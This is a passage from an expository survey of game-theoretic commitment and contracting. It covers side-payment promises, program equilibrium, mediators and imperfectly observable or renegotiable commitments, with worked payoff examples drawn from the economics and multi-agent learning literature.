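| **A withholds** | 2.99, 0.01 | 0, 0 |

A now does better by withholding, whatever B does. B can see this, so it contributes and gets 0.01 instead of 0. A ends with 2.99 instead of 2. The promised payment for B's unit makes B willing to contribute alone, and the promised payment for A's own unit makes it credible that A will not contribute.

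Jackson and Wilkie explain the failure through a player's solo payoff, which is the most the player could secure if it alone could make promises, assuming that the worst equilibrium for it follows. In this game the solo payoff is 3 for each player. When both can make promises, each can still get 3 by promising to hand back whatever the other has promised and adding its own promises. A stable pair of promises would therefore have to give each player at least 3, which is impossible because no outcome is worth more than 4 in total. In the only remaining equilibria, the players choose their promises at random, and these equilibria are inefficient.

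Not every prisoner's dilemma fails in this way. In the notation of the previous section, a player that defects and pays the other just enough to cooperate anyway gets T − (P − S). If this is no more than the R from mutual cooperation, the scheme isn't worth using. Applied to a symmetric prisoner's dilemma, Jackson and Wilkie's theorem for two players therefore allows mutual cooperation in equilibrium when

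T − R ≤ P − S

These two differences also determined how large a payment had to be. In the public goods example, the gain from defecting is 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so cooperation fails. Jackson and Wilkie give another dilemma, with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, in which both differences are 1 and the players can sustain cooperation. Both are also 1 in the dilemma with prison sentences. Tewolde and colleagues summarise Jackson and Wilkie's paper as showing that such promises will not achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. This summary is too broad, because cooperation is possible in equilibrium even in the version used in Tewolde and colleagues' own benchmark.

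### How promises can destroy a good equilibrium

Promises can also do damage in games that had no problem to begin with. Jackson and Wilkie give this example:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

Without promises, top-left is an equilibrium, and its total payoff of 4 is the highest in the table. But A, who chooses the row, would prefer the 3 in the middle. A can promise to pay B 4 if A plays any row other than the middle one, and 0.01 if B plays centre. A will then certainly play the middle row, B will play centre to get the 0.01, and A will get 2.99. B can use a similar scheme to get almost 3 from the bottom-right cell. Each player's solo payoff is 3, and together these exceed the total in any cell, so neither the efficient equilibrium nor any other equilibrium of the original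 game survives.

Geffner and colleagues show the same danger in a version of Chicken, where two drivers choose whether to swerve or go straight. The total payoff is highest when A swerves and B goes straight, which gives A 1 and B 2. A promises to pay B 20 if this happens. Swerving could now leave A with -19, so going straight becomes A's dominant action, and B has to swerve to avoid a crash. A gets 2 instead of 1 and never pays the 20, while B gets 0 instead of 2, and the total falls from 3 to 2. Like Schelling's house-buyer, A forces a concession from the other side by making its own too expensive.

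Jackson and Wilkie argue that letting the players make their promises in turn would not help. As long as each can respond to the other's promises, each can still secure its solo payoff.

### Where free promises do work

Coase's conclusion holds when only one party harms the other. In Jackson and Wilkie's example, a steel mill pollutes a laundry, and the laundry's output has no effect on the mill. The laundry pays the mill just enough to cover what it loses by producing less. The mill has no reason to manipulate the laundry's behaviour, so the arrangement is stable.

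In markets, the outcome depends on whether firms compete by setting prices or quantities. Two firms that set prices can sustain the monopoly price, with each promising to pay its rival half of the monopoly profit if it undercuts the rival's price. Two firms that set quantities cannot, because their solo payoffs together exceed the monopoly profit. "Efficient" here means best for the two firms, and their customers are better off when the promises fail.

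Adding a third player makes commitments harder to undo. Suppose A commits itself to a move by promising to pay some large amount M to each other player if it does anything else. With two players, B can undo this by promising to pay M back, which costs B nothing because it would receive M from A. With three players, B would have to pay back 2M while receiving only M, so the commitment holds. Jackson and Wilkie prove that with three or more players, every Nash equilibrium of the original game survives, and players can sustain any outcome that leaves each of them at least as well off as some Nash equilibrium. Two players can get the same benefit by bringing in a third party with no stake in the game, who in effect holds their deposits.

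This is good for cooperation, but mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium and survives with the others. The result also assumes that players deviate one at a time. Together, B and C can afford to undo A's commitment.

The failures with two players also matter for the single-proposer theorem. Jackson and Wilkie point out that after two players sign a contract, one may still gain by making a further promise that undoes part of it. A clause forbidding other contracts would prevent this. So would a contract that splits the total payoff equally in every outcome, because both players then want the same thing and neither can gain by manipulating the other. In the dilemma with prison sentences, the contract that makes a lone defector pay 1.5 has this property, since it leaves each player with −1.5 when one defects.

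### Narrower promises, and experiments with people

Before Jackson and Wilkie, economists had found that promises made before play lead to efficient contributions. These earlier models allowed only certain kinds of promise, such as a promise to match another player's contribution. Jackson and Wilkie attribute the difference between the earlier findings and their own to this restriction.

In their public goods example, the restriction lets each player pay only for the other's contribution, so A can no longer commit itself to withholding by promising to pay if it contributes. When B has promised 2 for A's contribution, contributing is never worse for A than withholding, and it is better if B withholds. If A contributes, B will contribute too only if A pays it at least 2. By offering less, A risks an equilibrium in which it contributes alone and gets 1 instead of 2.

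Experiments with people have used promises of this narrower kind. In *Preplay Contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (1999), James Andreoni and Hal Varian let each player offer, before the game, to pay the other for cooperating. The offers made cooperation more common, though far from universal. Andreoni and Varian suspected that people's taste for cooperation and fairness affected how they responded to the incentives.

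Gary Charness, Guillaume Fréchette and Cheng-Zhong Qin ran a similar experiment in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2007). Both players chose at the same time how much to pay the other for cooperating, saw the two amounts and then played. Cooperation was much less likely when the experimenters did not allow payments. In these games, the payments that could support cooperation in equilibrium also left mutual defection as an equilibrium, as in the stag hunt that a payment of 1.5 created in the previous section, so the players still had to trust each other to cooperate. They were most likely to cooperate when the two payments were large enough to support cooperation and identical, which standard theory gives no reason to expect.

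These results are consistent with Jackson and Wilkie. The people in the experiments could not promise payments that depended on their own moves, so they could not use the scheme that breaks cooperation. The payoffs may also have helped. When T − R is smaller than P − S in a symmetric dilemma, payments can be large enough to support cooperation and still leave mutual defection stable, and cooperation is possible even with unrestricted promises.

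### When a right to refuse helps

In Jackson and Wilkie's model, players must accept any payment the others promise them. Yamada (2003), in *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments*, asked whether a right to refuse payments would restore efficiency, and the answer depends on when the players use that right.

In Yamada's first model, each player announces its promises and, at the same time, the outcomes in which it will accept payments from the other. This does not solve the public goods dilemma. For both players to contribute, something must stop A from withholding, so A must have promised to pay B in that case and B must have agreed to accept the payment. A can exploit B's agreement by changing the promise to 1.5 if A withholds and B contributes, promising nothing else, and refusing all payments from B. When A withholds and B contributes, A now gets 2.5 and B gets 0.5. That outcome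 is the only equilibrium, and it gives A more than the 2 from mutual contribution. If the players had planned an unequal split that gave A more than 2, B would have done this instead.

In the other models, a player's acceptance can depend on what the others have promised. Each player can then accept the other's promises only if they are exactly the agreed payments, and otherwise refuse them all. If A changes its promise to 1.5, B refuses the payment and no longer has any reason to contribute alone. Yamada shows that, with this kind of acceptance, two players can reach any efficient outcome and divide the total in any way that gives each at least what it gets in some equilibrium of the original game that does not involve randomising. For larger groups, the proof also uses promises that depend on whether everyone accepts.

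Yamada's solution has a practical advantage over Jackson and Wilkie's three-player solution, which relied on threats to pay enormous sums. If nobody's agreed payoff is negative, players under Yamada's contracts never pay more in any outcome than they earn from the game in that outcome.

### Small promises over several rounds

Geffner and colleagues consider a similar safeguard, in which any player can cancel all promises after seeing them. They use a game where each player can stay or switch:

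| | B stays | B switches |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays** | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| **A switches** | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

If both players switch, they get 7 in total, but B gets −3. A promise of 1 from A would be enough to make switching together an equilibrium, because if A switches, B would then get −2 whether it switches or stays. But B would still be worse off than with the 0 it started with. If B can cancel the promises, it can hold out for more. For example, both players may expect A to promise 6, which would give A 4 and B 3, and expect to cancel all promises and stay if A promises anything else. With a right to cancel, the players can reach any division of the maximum total that improves on some equilibrium of the original game.

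Geffner and colleagues consider this right unrealistic, because it lets players nullify contracts that are supposed to be binding. Their own protocol never cancels a promise. In each round, every player may add promises to pay another player or to destroy some of its own payoff, up to a small cap for each outcome. Everyone sees the new promises and votes on whether to continue. If anyone votes to stop, the players play the game with all the promises made so far.

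With a cap of 1 in the example above, A adds 1 to its promise in each of six rounds. The payoffs from switching together change from 10 and −3 to 9 and −2 after the first round, and reach 4 and 3 after the last. If anyone departs from this schedule, the process stops and both players stay and get 0 each. This threat is credible because a player who switches alone gets 2 less than by staying, and a single promise of at most 1 can't make up the difference. A loses nothing from its earlier promises if the process breaks down, because they apply only when both players switch.

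The protocol also works in Jackson and Wilkie's public goods dilemma. With the cap at 0.5, each player can commit in every round to destroying another 0.5 of its own payoff if it withholds while the other contributes. After five rounds, withholding alone would yield 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, which is less than the 2 from contributing together, so both can contribute without destroying anything. If A tries to buy B's contribution along the way, it has to offer more than 1, but it can add only 0.5 before B can stop the process. Both then withhold, and A gets 0 instead of 2.

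Geffner and colleagues prove that this approach works for any finite game, apart from some degenerate cases. Starting from an equilibrium of the original game, the players can reach any division of the maximum welfare that makes them all strictly better off. The cap must be small enough for the particular game that no single round of promises can remove the threat that deters players from deviating.

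A proof that players can reach an outcome does not show that they will. Players may struggle to find the right sequence of promises, or each may insist on a larger share, and inefficient equilibria still exist. Geffner and colleagues answer that their proofs supply explicit strategies, and that the players could agree on a default such as an equal split. Any bad equilibrium also has to stay close to one that the game already had, because a player can end the process after the first small promises. This limits the harm the protocol can do, whereas unlimited promises provide no such limit.

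### Proposals, votes and signatures

The benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues combines several of these rules. Every player proposes a contract, and the players then approve as many proposals as they like. The proposal with the most approvals wins, with ties broken at random, and takes effect only if the players accept it. Theorem 1 of the paper shows that if a combination of moves in a one-shot game makes every player strictly better off than a Nash equilibrium does, the players can obtain its payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the enlarged game.

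In the dilemma with prison sentences, both players could propose that a lone defector pays 1.5, approve this contract, sign it and cooperate. If either of them proposes or approves something else, both refuse to sign and then defect. A player who asks for a signing payment of 1 therefore gets −2 instead of −1, so the players can keep the equal division that is lost when only one of them proposes.

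The protection depends on mutual refusal being an equilibrium, because otherwise the threat to refuse would not be credible. But players who can refuse together after a greedy proposal can also refuse together after a reasonable one, so the equilibrium mentioned earlier, in which everyone refuses and defects, remains. This cannot happen under the single-proposer rule with two players, because the proposer is already committed and the other player's answer decides whether the contract takes effect. Together, the two theorems show that the single-proposer rule guarantees efficiency but gives the gain to one side, while proposals and votes allow an equal split but do not guarantee that anyone will sign.

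When the terms are fixed in advance, players don't bargain over how to divide the gains and decide only whether to sign. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026) studies this in prisoner's dilemmas with any number of players, using a contract that makes players lose payoff instead of paying one another. If the contract takes effect only when everyone signs, signing is a dominant strategy, because a player who signs either gets the better outcome or ends up where it would have been anyway. Mutual refusal can remain an equilibrium only because a player who signs alone neither gains nor loses. This could still be an obstacle for agents that learn by trial and error, because signing brings no extra payoff until all the others happen to sign in the same round.

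## Contracts that bind actions instead of moving payments

An action contract fixes or restricts what a player will do, without changing the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains nothing by binding only itself. If A gives up the option of defecting, B still does better by defecting, and A ends up with −3. The research agenda *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that conditional commitments can solve this game, though unconditional ones cannot. A must be able to commit to cooperating only if B has made the same commitment.

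According to *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010), each party's commitment to honour a legal contract depends on the other party's commitment to honour it.

### Promises that refer to each other

Some pairs of conditional promises do not determine what either player will do. If A and B each promise to match the other's move, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with their promises. If A promises to match B's move and B promises to do the opposite of A's, no pair of moves is consistent with both promises. Kalai and colleagues also give a commercial example, in which two shops each advertise an item at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. The shops can't both keep their promises, because each shop's price would have to be $50 lower than the other's.

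Both players move at the same time, so neither can react to the other's move. Nigel Howard tried to solve this problem in 1971 with an infinite hierarchy of rules. At the lowest level a player picks a move, and at each higher level it picks a response to the other player's rule from the level below. The hierarchy avoids contradictions, but Kalai and colleagues suspect that few people applied it because it is so complex.

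Their own solution uses commitment devices. A device is anything to which a player can irrevocably hand over its choice of move, such as an agent with fixed instructions. A device's move depends on which device the other player has chosen, but not on the move that the other device makes, so every pair of devices leads to exactly one pair of moves. For example, the shops could each promise to match any lower price that a competitor has advertised. If they advertise $500 and $450, both sell at $450.

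Their example for the prisoner's dilemma is a divorce in which each spouse can be cooperative or aggressive, and each may hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates when facing another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, they cooperate, and if one switches to anything else, the other's lawyer becomes aggressive.

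A spouse can also do without a lawyer. Kalai and colleagues call a set of devices voluntary if each player can still choose its own move and the other player's device cannot base its action on that move. A flexible lawyer therefore has to be aggressive towards every spouse without a lawyer, even one who intends to cooperate.

### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai and colleagues prove that for any two-player game with finitely many moves, there is a set of voluntary devices under which every pair of payoffs that meets two conditions can arise in a Nash equilibrium. The pair must come from a single outcome of the underlying game or be an average over several outcomes chosen with fixed probabilities. Each player must also get at least its minimax value, which is the lowest payoff the other player can hold it to. Such results are called folk theorems, after a similar result about repeated games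 that many game theorists knew before anyone published it.

In the prisoner's dilemma with prison sentences, each player's minimax value is −2, because a player can always defect and the worst the other can then do is defect too. Mutual cooperation gives each player −1, so it is reachable, and so are some unequal outcomes. For example, if a coin toss decides between mutual cooperation and A defecting alone, on average A gets −0.5 and B gets −2.

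The proof relies on punishment. Each player's device carries out the agreed plan if the other player has chosen a matching device, and otherwise makes the move that holds the other player to its minimax value. No player can then gain by choosing a different device. The punishment may also hurt the player who imposes it, but that player has committed to the device and can no longer back out.

Some games also need a shared lottery. Kalai and colleagues give this example:

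| | B fights | B relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **A relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

No cell gives both players more than 2. If they played many times they could take turns getting the 10, but in a single game they have to toss a coin for it, which is worth 5 to each on average. They can do this without trusting each other or a third party. Each device contains a number between 0 and 1. The devices add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. If the result is below 0.5, A fights and B relinquishes; otherwise the roles are reversed. If either player picks its number at random, every result is equally likely whatever number the other picks, so the other cannot change the odds. A player who submits a different plan faces an opponent who fights, and gets at most 2.

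Kalai and colleagues describe their devices as mathematical constructs and leave open which ones could exist in practice.

### Programs that read each other

A computer program could serve as a commitment device. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the two programs' texts are identical and defects otherwise.

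If both players submit this program, both cooperate and get −1. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most −2. Neither player can gain by changing only its own program, which is what Tennenholtz means by a program equilibrium. In *Program equilibrium*, Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) credit the idea to a 1988 paper by J. V. Howard and its further formal development to Tennenholtz.

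The program avoids circularity because it treats the other program as text. It does not have to predict what the other program will do, so the comparison always finishes.

Tennenholtz extends the method to any number of players. Everyone submits the same program, and if one player's text differs, the others' programs hold that player to its minimax value. This also gives a folk theorem, but a narrower one than Kalai and colleagues', because his programs randomise independently. In the fighting game above, the shared lottery gives each player 5, while the best equal payoff without it is 3.125, which the players get if each fights with probability 5/8.

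The weakness of Tennenholtz's program is that it requires identical text. If two programmers have the same idea, but one adds a space or writes "if yours equals mine" instead of "if mine equals yours", their programs will defect against each other. So the players have to agree on the exact wording beforehand. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call these equilibria "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, and study programs that run the opponent's program instead of comparing its text, so that they treat opponents that act the same in the same way.

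Running the opponent's program brings the circularity back, because A's program runs B's, which runs A's, without end. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) breaks the loop with a program that cooperates with some small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, each layer of simulation has a chance ε of being the last. The chain stops after 1/ε layers on average, the last layer cooperates, and every layer above copies it. Oesterheld likens the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move.

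This program also deters defection. In the dilemma with prison sentences, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. If B's program cooperates with probability q, the program it faces cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. Raising q from 0 to 1 therefore loses B 1 and gains it 2(1 − ε), so B does best to always cooperate whenever ε is below one half.

All of this assumes that players can read one another's programs and that the programs are final. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that parts of the code may be impossible to inspect, or that its owner may change it after inspection. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), which is about training agents to make commitments, adds that revealing source code may be impractical.

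### Mediators

With a mediator, players don't need to read each other's code. *Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) models a mediator as a reliable third party that offers to make moves on the players' behalf. It follows a fixed rule that specifies its moves for each possible group of players who delegate to it. It cannot force anyone to delegate, and a player who declines makes its own move.

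In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator's rule can be to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. With the prison sentences as payoffs, the game becomes:

| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 | −3, 0 |
| **A defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |
| **A delegates** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 | −1, −1 |

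Delegating is weakly dominant for A, which means that it is never worse than another choice and is better than each of the others in at least one case. Delegating and defecting both give A 0 if B cooperates and −2 if B defects, but if B delegates, A gets −1 by delegating and −2 by defecting. Delegating is better for A than cooperating whatever B does.

This works because of the rule for a lone delegator. If the mediator cooperated for anyone who asked, delegating would be the same as cooperating, and a player could exploit a partner who delegated.

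Mutual defection is still a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches to delegating alone still gets −2. But the equilibrium is fragile, because A does strictly better by delegating if A thinks there is any chance that B will delegate. In a stag hunt, by contrast, a player who tries for the good outcome alone takes a loss.

A mediator can also help when only one player is tempted to cheat. In the trust game described earlier, if both players delegate, the mediator could invest and share the returns. If only the investor delegates, it could hold back the investment, and if only the second player delegates, it could keep the returns. Each player gets 10 when both delegate, and a player who refuses while the other delegates gets at most 4.

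Monderer and Tennenholtz designed mediators to find agreements that hold even if several players change their strategies together. Mutual delegation meets this standard, but mutual defection does not, because both players gain by switching to cooperation together. In *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, Tennenholtz reports a result for symmetric games, in which all players have the same moves and face the same payoffs. A mediator can achieve the highest total payoff and withstand joint changes by any group of up to k players whenever the total number of players is divisible by k! (that is, 1 × 2 × … × k). Any even number of players can therefore be protected against pairs, and a group the size of Israel's 120-member parliament can be protected against groups of up to five, since 5! is 120.

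Divisibility does not matter if players deviate only individually. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) cites Monderer and Tennenholtz for the result that in every symmetric game, some mediator can make a welfare-maximizing outcome an equilibrium.

### Action contracts and payment contracts compared

The two kinds of contract need different things to be verifiable. Under a conditional action contract, each player, or its device, has to know before play that the other's commitment is real and irrevocable. If a program or mediator then makes the moves, nobody has to find out who did what. Under a payment contract, the checks come later, when whoever enforces it has to establish the states and moves on which the payments depend and be able to collect. But nobody needs to inspect how an agent chooses its moves. This is a considerable advantage with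 learning agents, whose policies are often neural networks that people cannot simply read.

Contracts that bind actions also differ from payment contracts in what the parties have to write down. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, gave reinforcement learners contracts about their future actions. When each player has two moves, such a contract only has to name one. In Cleanup, the river-cleaning game, cleaning the river takes a long sequence of moves that depends on where the agent and the waste are, and Christoffersen and colleagues object that somebody would have to write out this policy by hand. A payment contract could instead pay an agent for each piece of waste it removes and let it learn how. The parties still have to decide what to pay for, and a poor choice could reward the wrong behaviour.

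Cleanup is also Christoffersen and colleagues' main example against action contracts, because cleaning earns no reward. Suppose each of two agents eats 1 apple if nobody cleans. If A spends the game cleaning, B eats 10 and A eats none. A contract that only bound A to clean would leave A with 0 instead of 1, so A would refuse it. A payment contract could have B give A 4 of its reward, leaving A with 4 and B with 6.

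I think this objection is right about a contract that only assigns the cleaning to one agent, but action contracts can do more. The agents could take turns cleaning or draw lots for it, which would be worth 5 to each on average. They could also agree that B must leave some of the apples for A. However, an action contract cannot compensate A with anything that the game's own outcomes do not provide.

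This limit determines which outcomes are reachable. In the earlier example where player 2 pays 5 for the top row, player 1 can guarantee itself 1 by choosing the bottom row, and no cell of the original game gives it more. The only payoffs that meet both conditions of the commitment folk theorem are therefore 1 for player 1 and 0 for player 2, the same as without any contract, whereas a payment of 5 gives each player 5.

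In the prisoner's dilemma, a payment contract can also give A more than an action contract can. If B gets only −2, A can get at most −0.5 from an action contract, using the coin toss described above. A payment contract can give A 0, by the single-proposer theorem. The payment divides the total of −2 from mutual cooperation, whereas the action contract can favour A only by having A sometimes defect, which lowers the total to −2.5.

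Payments lose their advantage when players cannot transfer payoff, but action contracts still work. The prisoners, for example, cannot serve each other's sentences, but they can still use an action contract. Kalai and colleagues discuss a dispute over something precious and indivisible, such as custody of a child. If one side insists and the other yields, the side that insists gets 3 and the side that yields gets 2. Otherwise both get 0. A binding lottery over who yields gives each side 2.5 on average without any payment.

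Hughes and colleagues study another game in which players can benefit from an action contract without paying each other. Three players each choose one of two moves. If all three match, each gets a third of a point. If one differs from the other two, it gets nothing and they get half a point each. When the third player always makes the same move, the first two do best if both make the opposite move, but either one gets nothing if it does so alone. Without contracts, the learners settled on copying the third player. A contract binding both to the opposite move would raise each one's payoff from 1/3 to 1/2. The third player would lose its third of a point, so total welfare would not change.

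Parties can use both kinds of contract together. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) analyses games in which a leader publicly commits to a strategy and also promises payments that depend on the outcome. In Cleanup, B could commit both to staying out of part of the orchard and to paying A for cleaning.

### Which equilibrium the players reach

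Under a folk theorem, both good and bad outcomes can occur in equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, payoffs of −2 each and −1 each both meet the theorem's two conditions. Tewolde and colleagues' theorem for contracts also covers mediators, and universal defection remains a subgame-perfect equilibrium with mediators too.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the problem with a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office that stocks a huge number of contracts. The sale goes through only if both sign the same one. Every contract that benefits both of them is an equilibrium, so in theory they have no reason to pick one over another, and without talking they would probably pick different ones. Kalai and colleagues expect that cheap talk would usually be enough for them to sign the same contract. The talk need not be binding, because once they have settled on a contract, neither gains by signing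 another.

Another remedy is to offer fewer commitment devices. Kalai and colleagues suggest looking for sets of devices that support only efficient outcomes, or only fair ones. In *Commitment Design*, Xiong (2018) proves that a commitment protocol can always achieve Pareto efficiency, where no player could do better without another doing worse. Xiong contrasts this result with the folk theorem. The single-proposer rule for payment contracts has a similar effect because it excludes inefficient equilibria.

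Conditional commitments can even leave a player worse off than in the underlying game. Suppose A can burn B's crops, which would reduce A's payoff by 1 and B's by 5, and B can pay A 3. Without commitments, A has no reason to burn the crops and B has no reason to pay. But if A's device burns the crops unless B has committed to paying, B does better to pay 3 than to lose 5. The folk theorem allows this outcome because B loses less than the 5 that A can force it to lose. Under a payment contract that needs everyone's consent, B could refuse and return to the underlying game, where its crops are safe. With conditional commitments, B can still refuse, but A's device then burns the crops.

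## When commitments are hidden, renegotiated or used against others

The commitments in the previous sections were visible to everyone they had to influence, and nobody could withdraw them. Economists have studied what happens when either condition fails. They have also studied how a player can exploit the others by being the first to make a visible, final commitment.

### Commitments that others see imperfectly

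Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked whether moving first still helps a player when the other may misread the move. In his example, a leader and a follower each choose S or C. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives the payoffs, with the leader's first:

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
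| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader gets one more point from C than from S whatever the follower does, and the follower does best by matching the leader. If they move at the same time, both play C and get 4. If the leader moves first and the follower sees the move, the leader can play S and get 5, because the follower will match it. Economists call this a Stackelberg equilibrium, after the economist who described it for competing firms in 1934.

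Suppose the follower sees the wrong move 1% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader plays S, it will treat C as an error whenever it sees it, and play S anyway. But then the leader can get 6 by switching to C. The leader therefore cannot be certain to play S in equilibrium, and in the only equilibrium without randomising, both play C. The same argument holds for any error rate above zero, so Bagwell concluded that even slight noise eliminates the first mover's advantage.

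Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomise. In one such equilibrium of Bagwell's example, the leader plays S 99% of the time. When the follower sees C, a real C and a misread S are equally likely, so the follower is indifferent and can play C about 51% of the time, just often enough to cancel the leader's gain from switching to C. The leader gets 4.99 on average, almost as much as with perfect visibility. Turocy shows that an equilibrium with a high chance of S exists as long as the follower sees the right move at least 75% of the time. The equilibrium where both play C remains, along with a third in which the leader rarely plays S.

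For games with more players, *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) proves that, apart from degenerate cases, at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the game without noise is close to an equilibrium outcome of the game with slight noise.

If checking the leader's move slightly lowers the follower's payoff, this can do the same damage to commitment as noise. A follower who is already certain of the move will not check it, so the leader has no reason to play S. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that, in many standard games, a small payoff loss from checking reduces the players' equilibrium payoffs to what they would be if the leader's move were invisible. Commitment regains its value if the players are less than fully rational. It can also keep its value among rational players if the follower chooses how precisely to observe the move.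 Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, found a mixed-strategy equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment in a contest where the second mover can give up some payoff for a more precise signal.

In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) tested Bagwell's prediction on people, using a similar game. Three groups of 40 students played five rounds, with a new partner each time. With 1% noise, the number of leaders who played S rose from 13 out of 20 in the first round to 19 in the last. With 10% noise, it rose from 7 to 14. In a further session of ten rounds with 10% noise, 9 of the 11 leaders played S in each of the last three rounds. The followers mostly trusted the signal. Those who saw S played C in only 16 of 212 cases, and the leaders learned that committing to S benefited them.

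Huck and Müller's result may not carry over to learning agents, which they did not test. A reinforcement learner whose leader nearly always played S could learn to ignore the rare signals of C, just as Bagwell's rational follower does. The leader would then learn to play C, and the pair might never settle.

Noise is less of a problem for contracts that both players sign, because each knows what it signed. It matters more for conditional commitments but does not necessarily destroy them. Suppose the flexible lawyers of the previous section each misidentify the other lawyer 1% of the time. With the prison sentences as payoffs, two flexible lawyers give each spouse −1.01 on average, while a spouse who switches to a tough lawyer gets −1.98. The commitment survives because a lawyer with fixed instructions acts on what it sees, whereas Bagwell's follower can decide that a sighting must be an error.

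Players can also make a commitment visible by repeating it. The usual justification for assuming visibility in security games is that an attacker can watch a defender many times and learn how often she takes each action. Conitzer (2016) describes this justification in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, then asks what happens if the attacker can see only some aspects of what the defender does.

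### Contracts that rivals cannot see

A player can also commit by hiring a delegate under a contract that sets the delegate's pay. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) studied delegates whose contracts everyone can see in *Observable Contracts*. According to *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, such delegation leads to partial folk theorems, so players can reach outcomes in a single game that they could not reach by playing it themselves.

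Suppose players A and B in a prisoner's dilemma each pay a delegate 0.02 if both delegates cooperate, 0.01 if both defect, and nothing otherwise. Each delegate cares only about its pay, so it wants to match the other delegate's action, and both prefer to cooperate. If B instead pays its delegate to defect, A's delegate sees the new contract and defects too. B then gets about −2 instead of −1, so it has no reason to change the contract.

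If the contracts are secret, B can make the same change without A's delegate noticing. A's delegate keeps cooperating and B gets about 0. A has the same incentive, so both players end up with delegates who defect. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, showed that secret contracts of this kind do not change the set of Nash equilibrium outcomes under two conditions. Everyone must know that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent, such as getting it to work hard, and that employer and agent have the same preferences over income and effort.

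Katz expected these conditions to typically fail. A firm might have to pay its salesman a commission to make him work at all, and the commission might also make him sell aggressively. A rival who has never seen the contract can still infer that it probably includes a commission, so the commission also acts as a commitment, even though the firm needed it for another reason.

Secrecy also does less damage in games where players move in turn. The following example is adapted from *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009). A has 4 points to divide and offers B either 1 or 3. If B refuses, both get nothing. B would rather have 1 than nothing, so A offers 1. But if an outsider, C, has agreed to pay B 1.1 for refusing A's offer, B would refuse 1 and accept 3. If A can see this contract and nobody can cancel it, A offers 3. C never has to pay,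 so it loses nothing by signing without a fee.

If A cannot see the contract, there are two equilibria. In one, A expects the contract to exist and offers 3. In the other, A offers 1, and C refuses to sign because C would have to pay. Gerratana and Koçkesen explain that earlier work had shown that secret contracts can support every Nash equilibrium outcome of the original game, including those that would otherwise rest on empty threats. This does not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. These results on delegates and secret contracts are theorems about rational players, and the works cited for them do not test learning agents.

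### Contracts that the parties would rather cancel

*Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (2024) points out that a contract is easier to undo than a firm's investment in a large factory, because the parties can cancel the contract whenever both would benefit.

C's contract with B has this weakness. Suppose A offers 1 anyway. If B refuses, it collects 1.1 from C, and their combined payoff is 0. If B accepts, their combined payoff is 1. C could therefore pay B 0.5 to accept. B would end with 1.5 instead of 1.1, and C would lose 0.5 instead of 1.1. A can foresee this deal, so A offers 1 and the contract fails.

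Gerratana and Koçkesen explain in general terms why renegotiation can undermine a contract with an outsider. Such a contract changes a game by making a player act against the joint interest of that player and the outsider in a situation that should never arise. If it does arise, the two can gain by rewriting the contract. When both can see everything that has happened and can bargain without friction, the contract has no effect on the other player.

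*Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (Dewatripont, 1988) analyses a firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a competitor out of its market. The contract is meant to make the firm produce so much after the competitor enters that entry would be unprofitable. But once the competitor has entered, the firm and its workers would both prefer to cut production. If they have the same information, they will agree to do so, and the contract therefore does not deter entry.

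Dewatripont found that private information, which usually makes bargains worse, can help parties commit themselves against an outsider even when they can renegotiate their contract. Suppose the firm knows how strong demand is and its workers do not. If the firm proposes lower output and lower pay, the workers cannot tell whether demand is weak or the firm just wants to pay them less. The two sides may then fail to agree on a cut, which makes the threat of high production credible.

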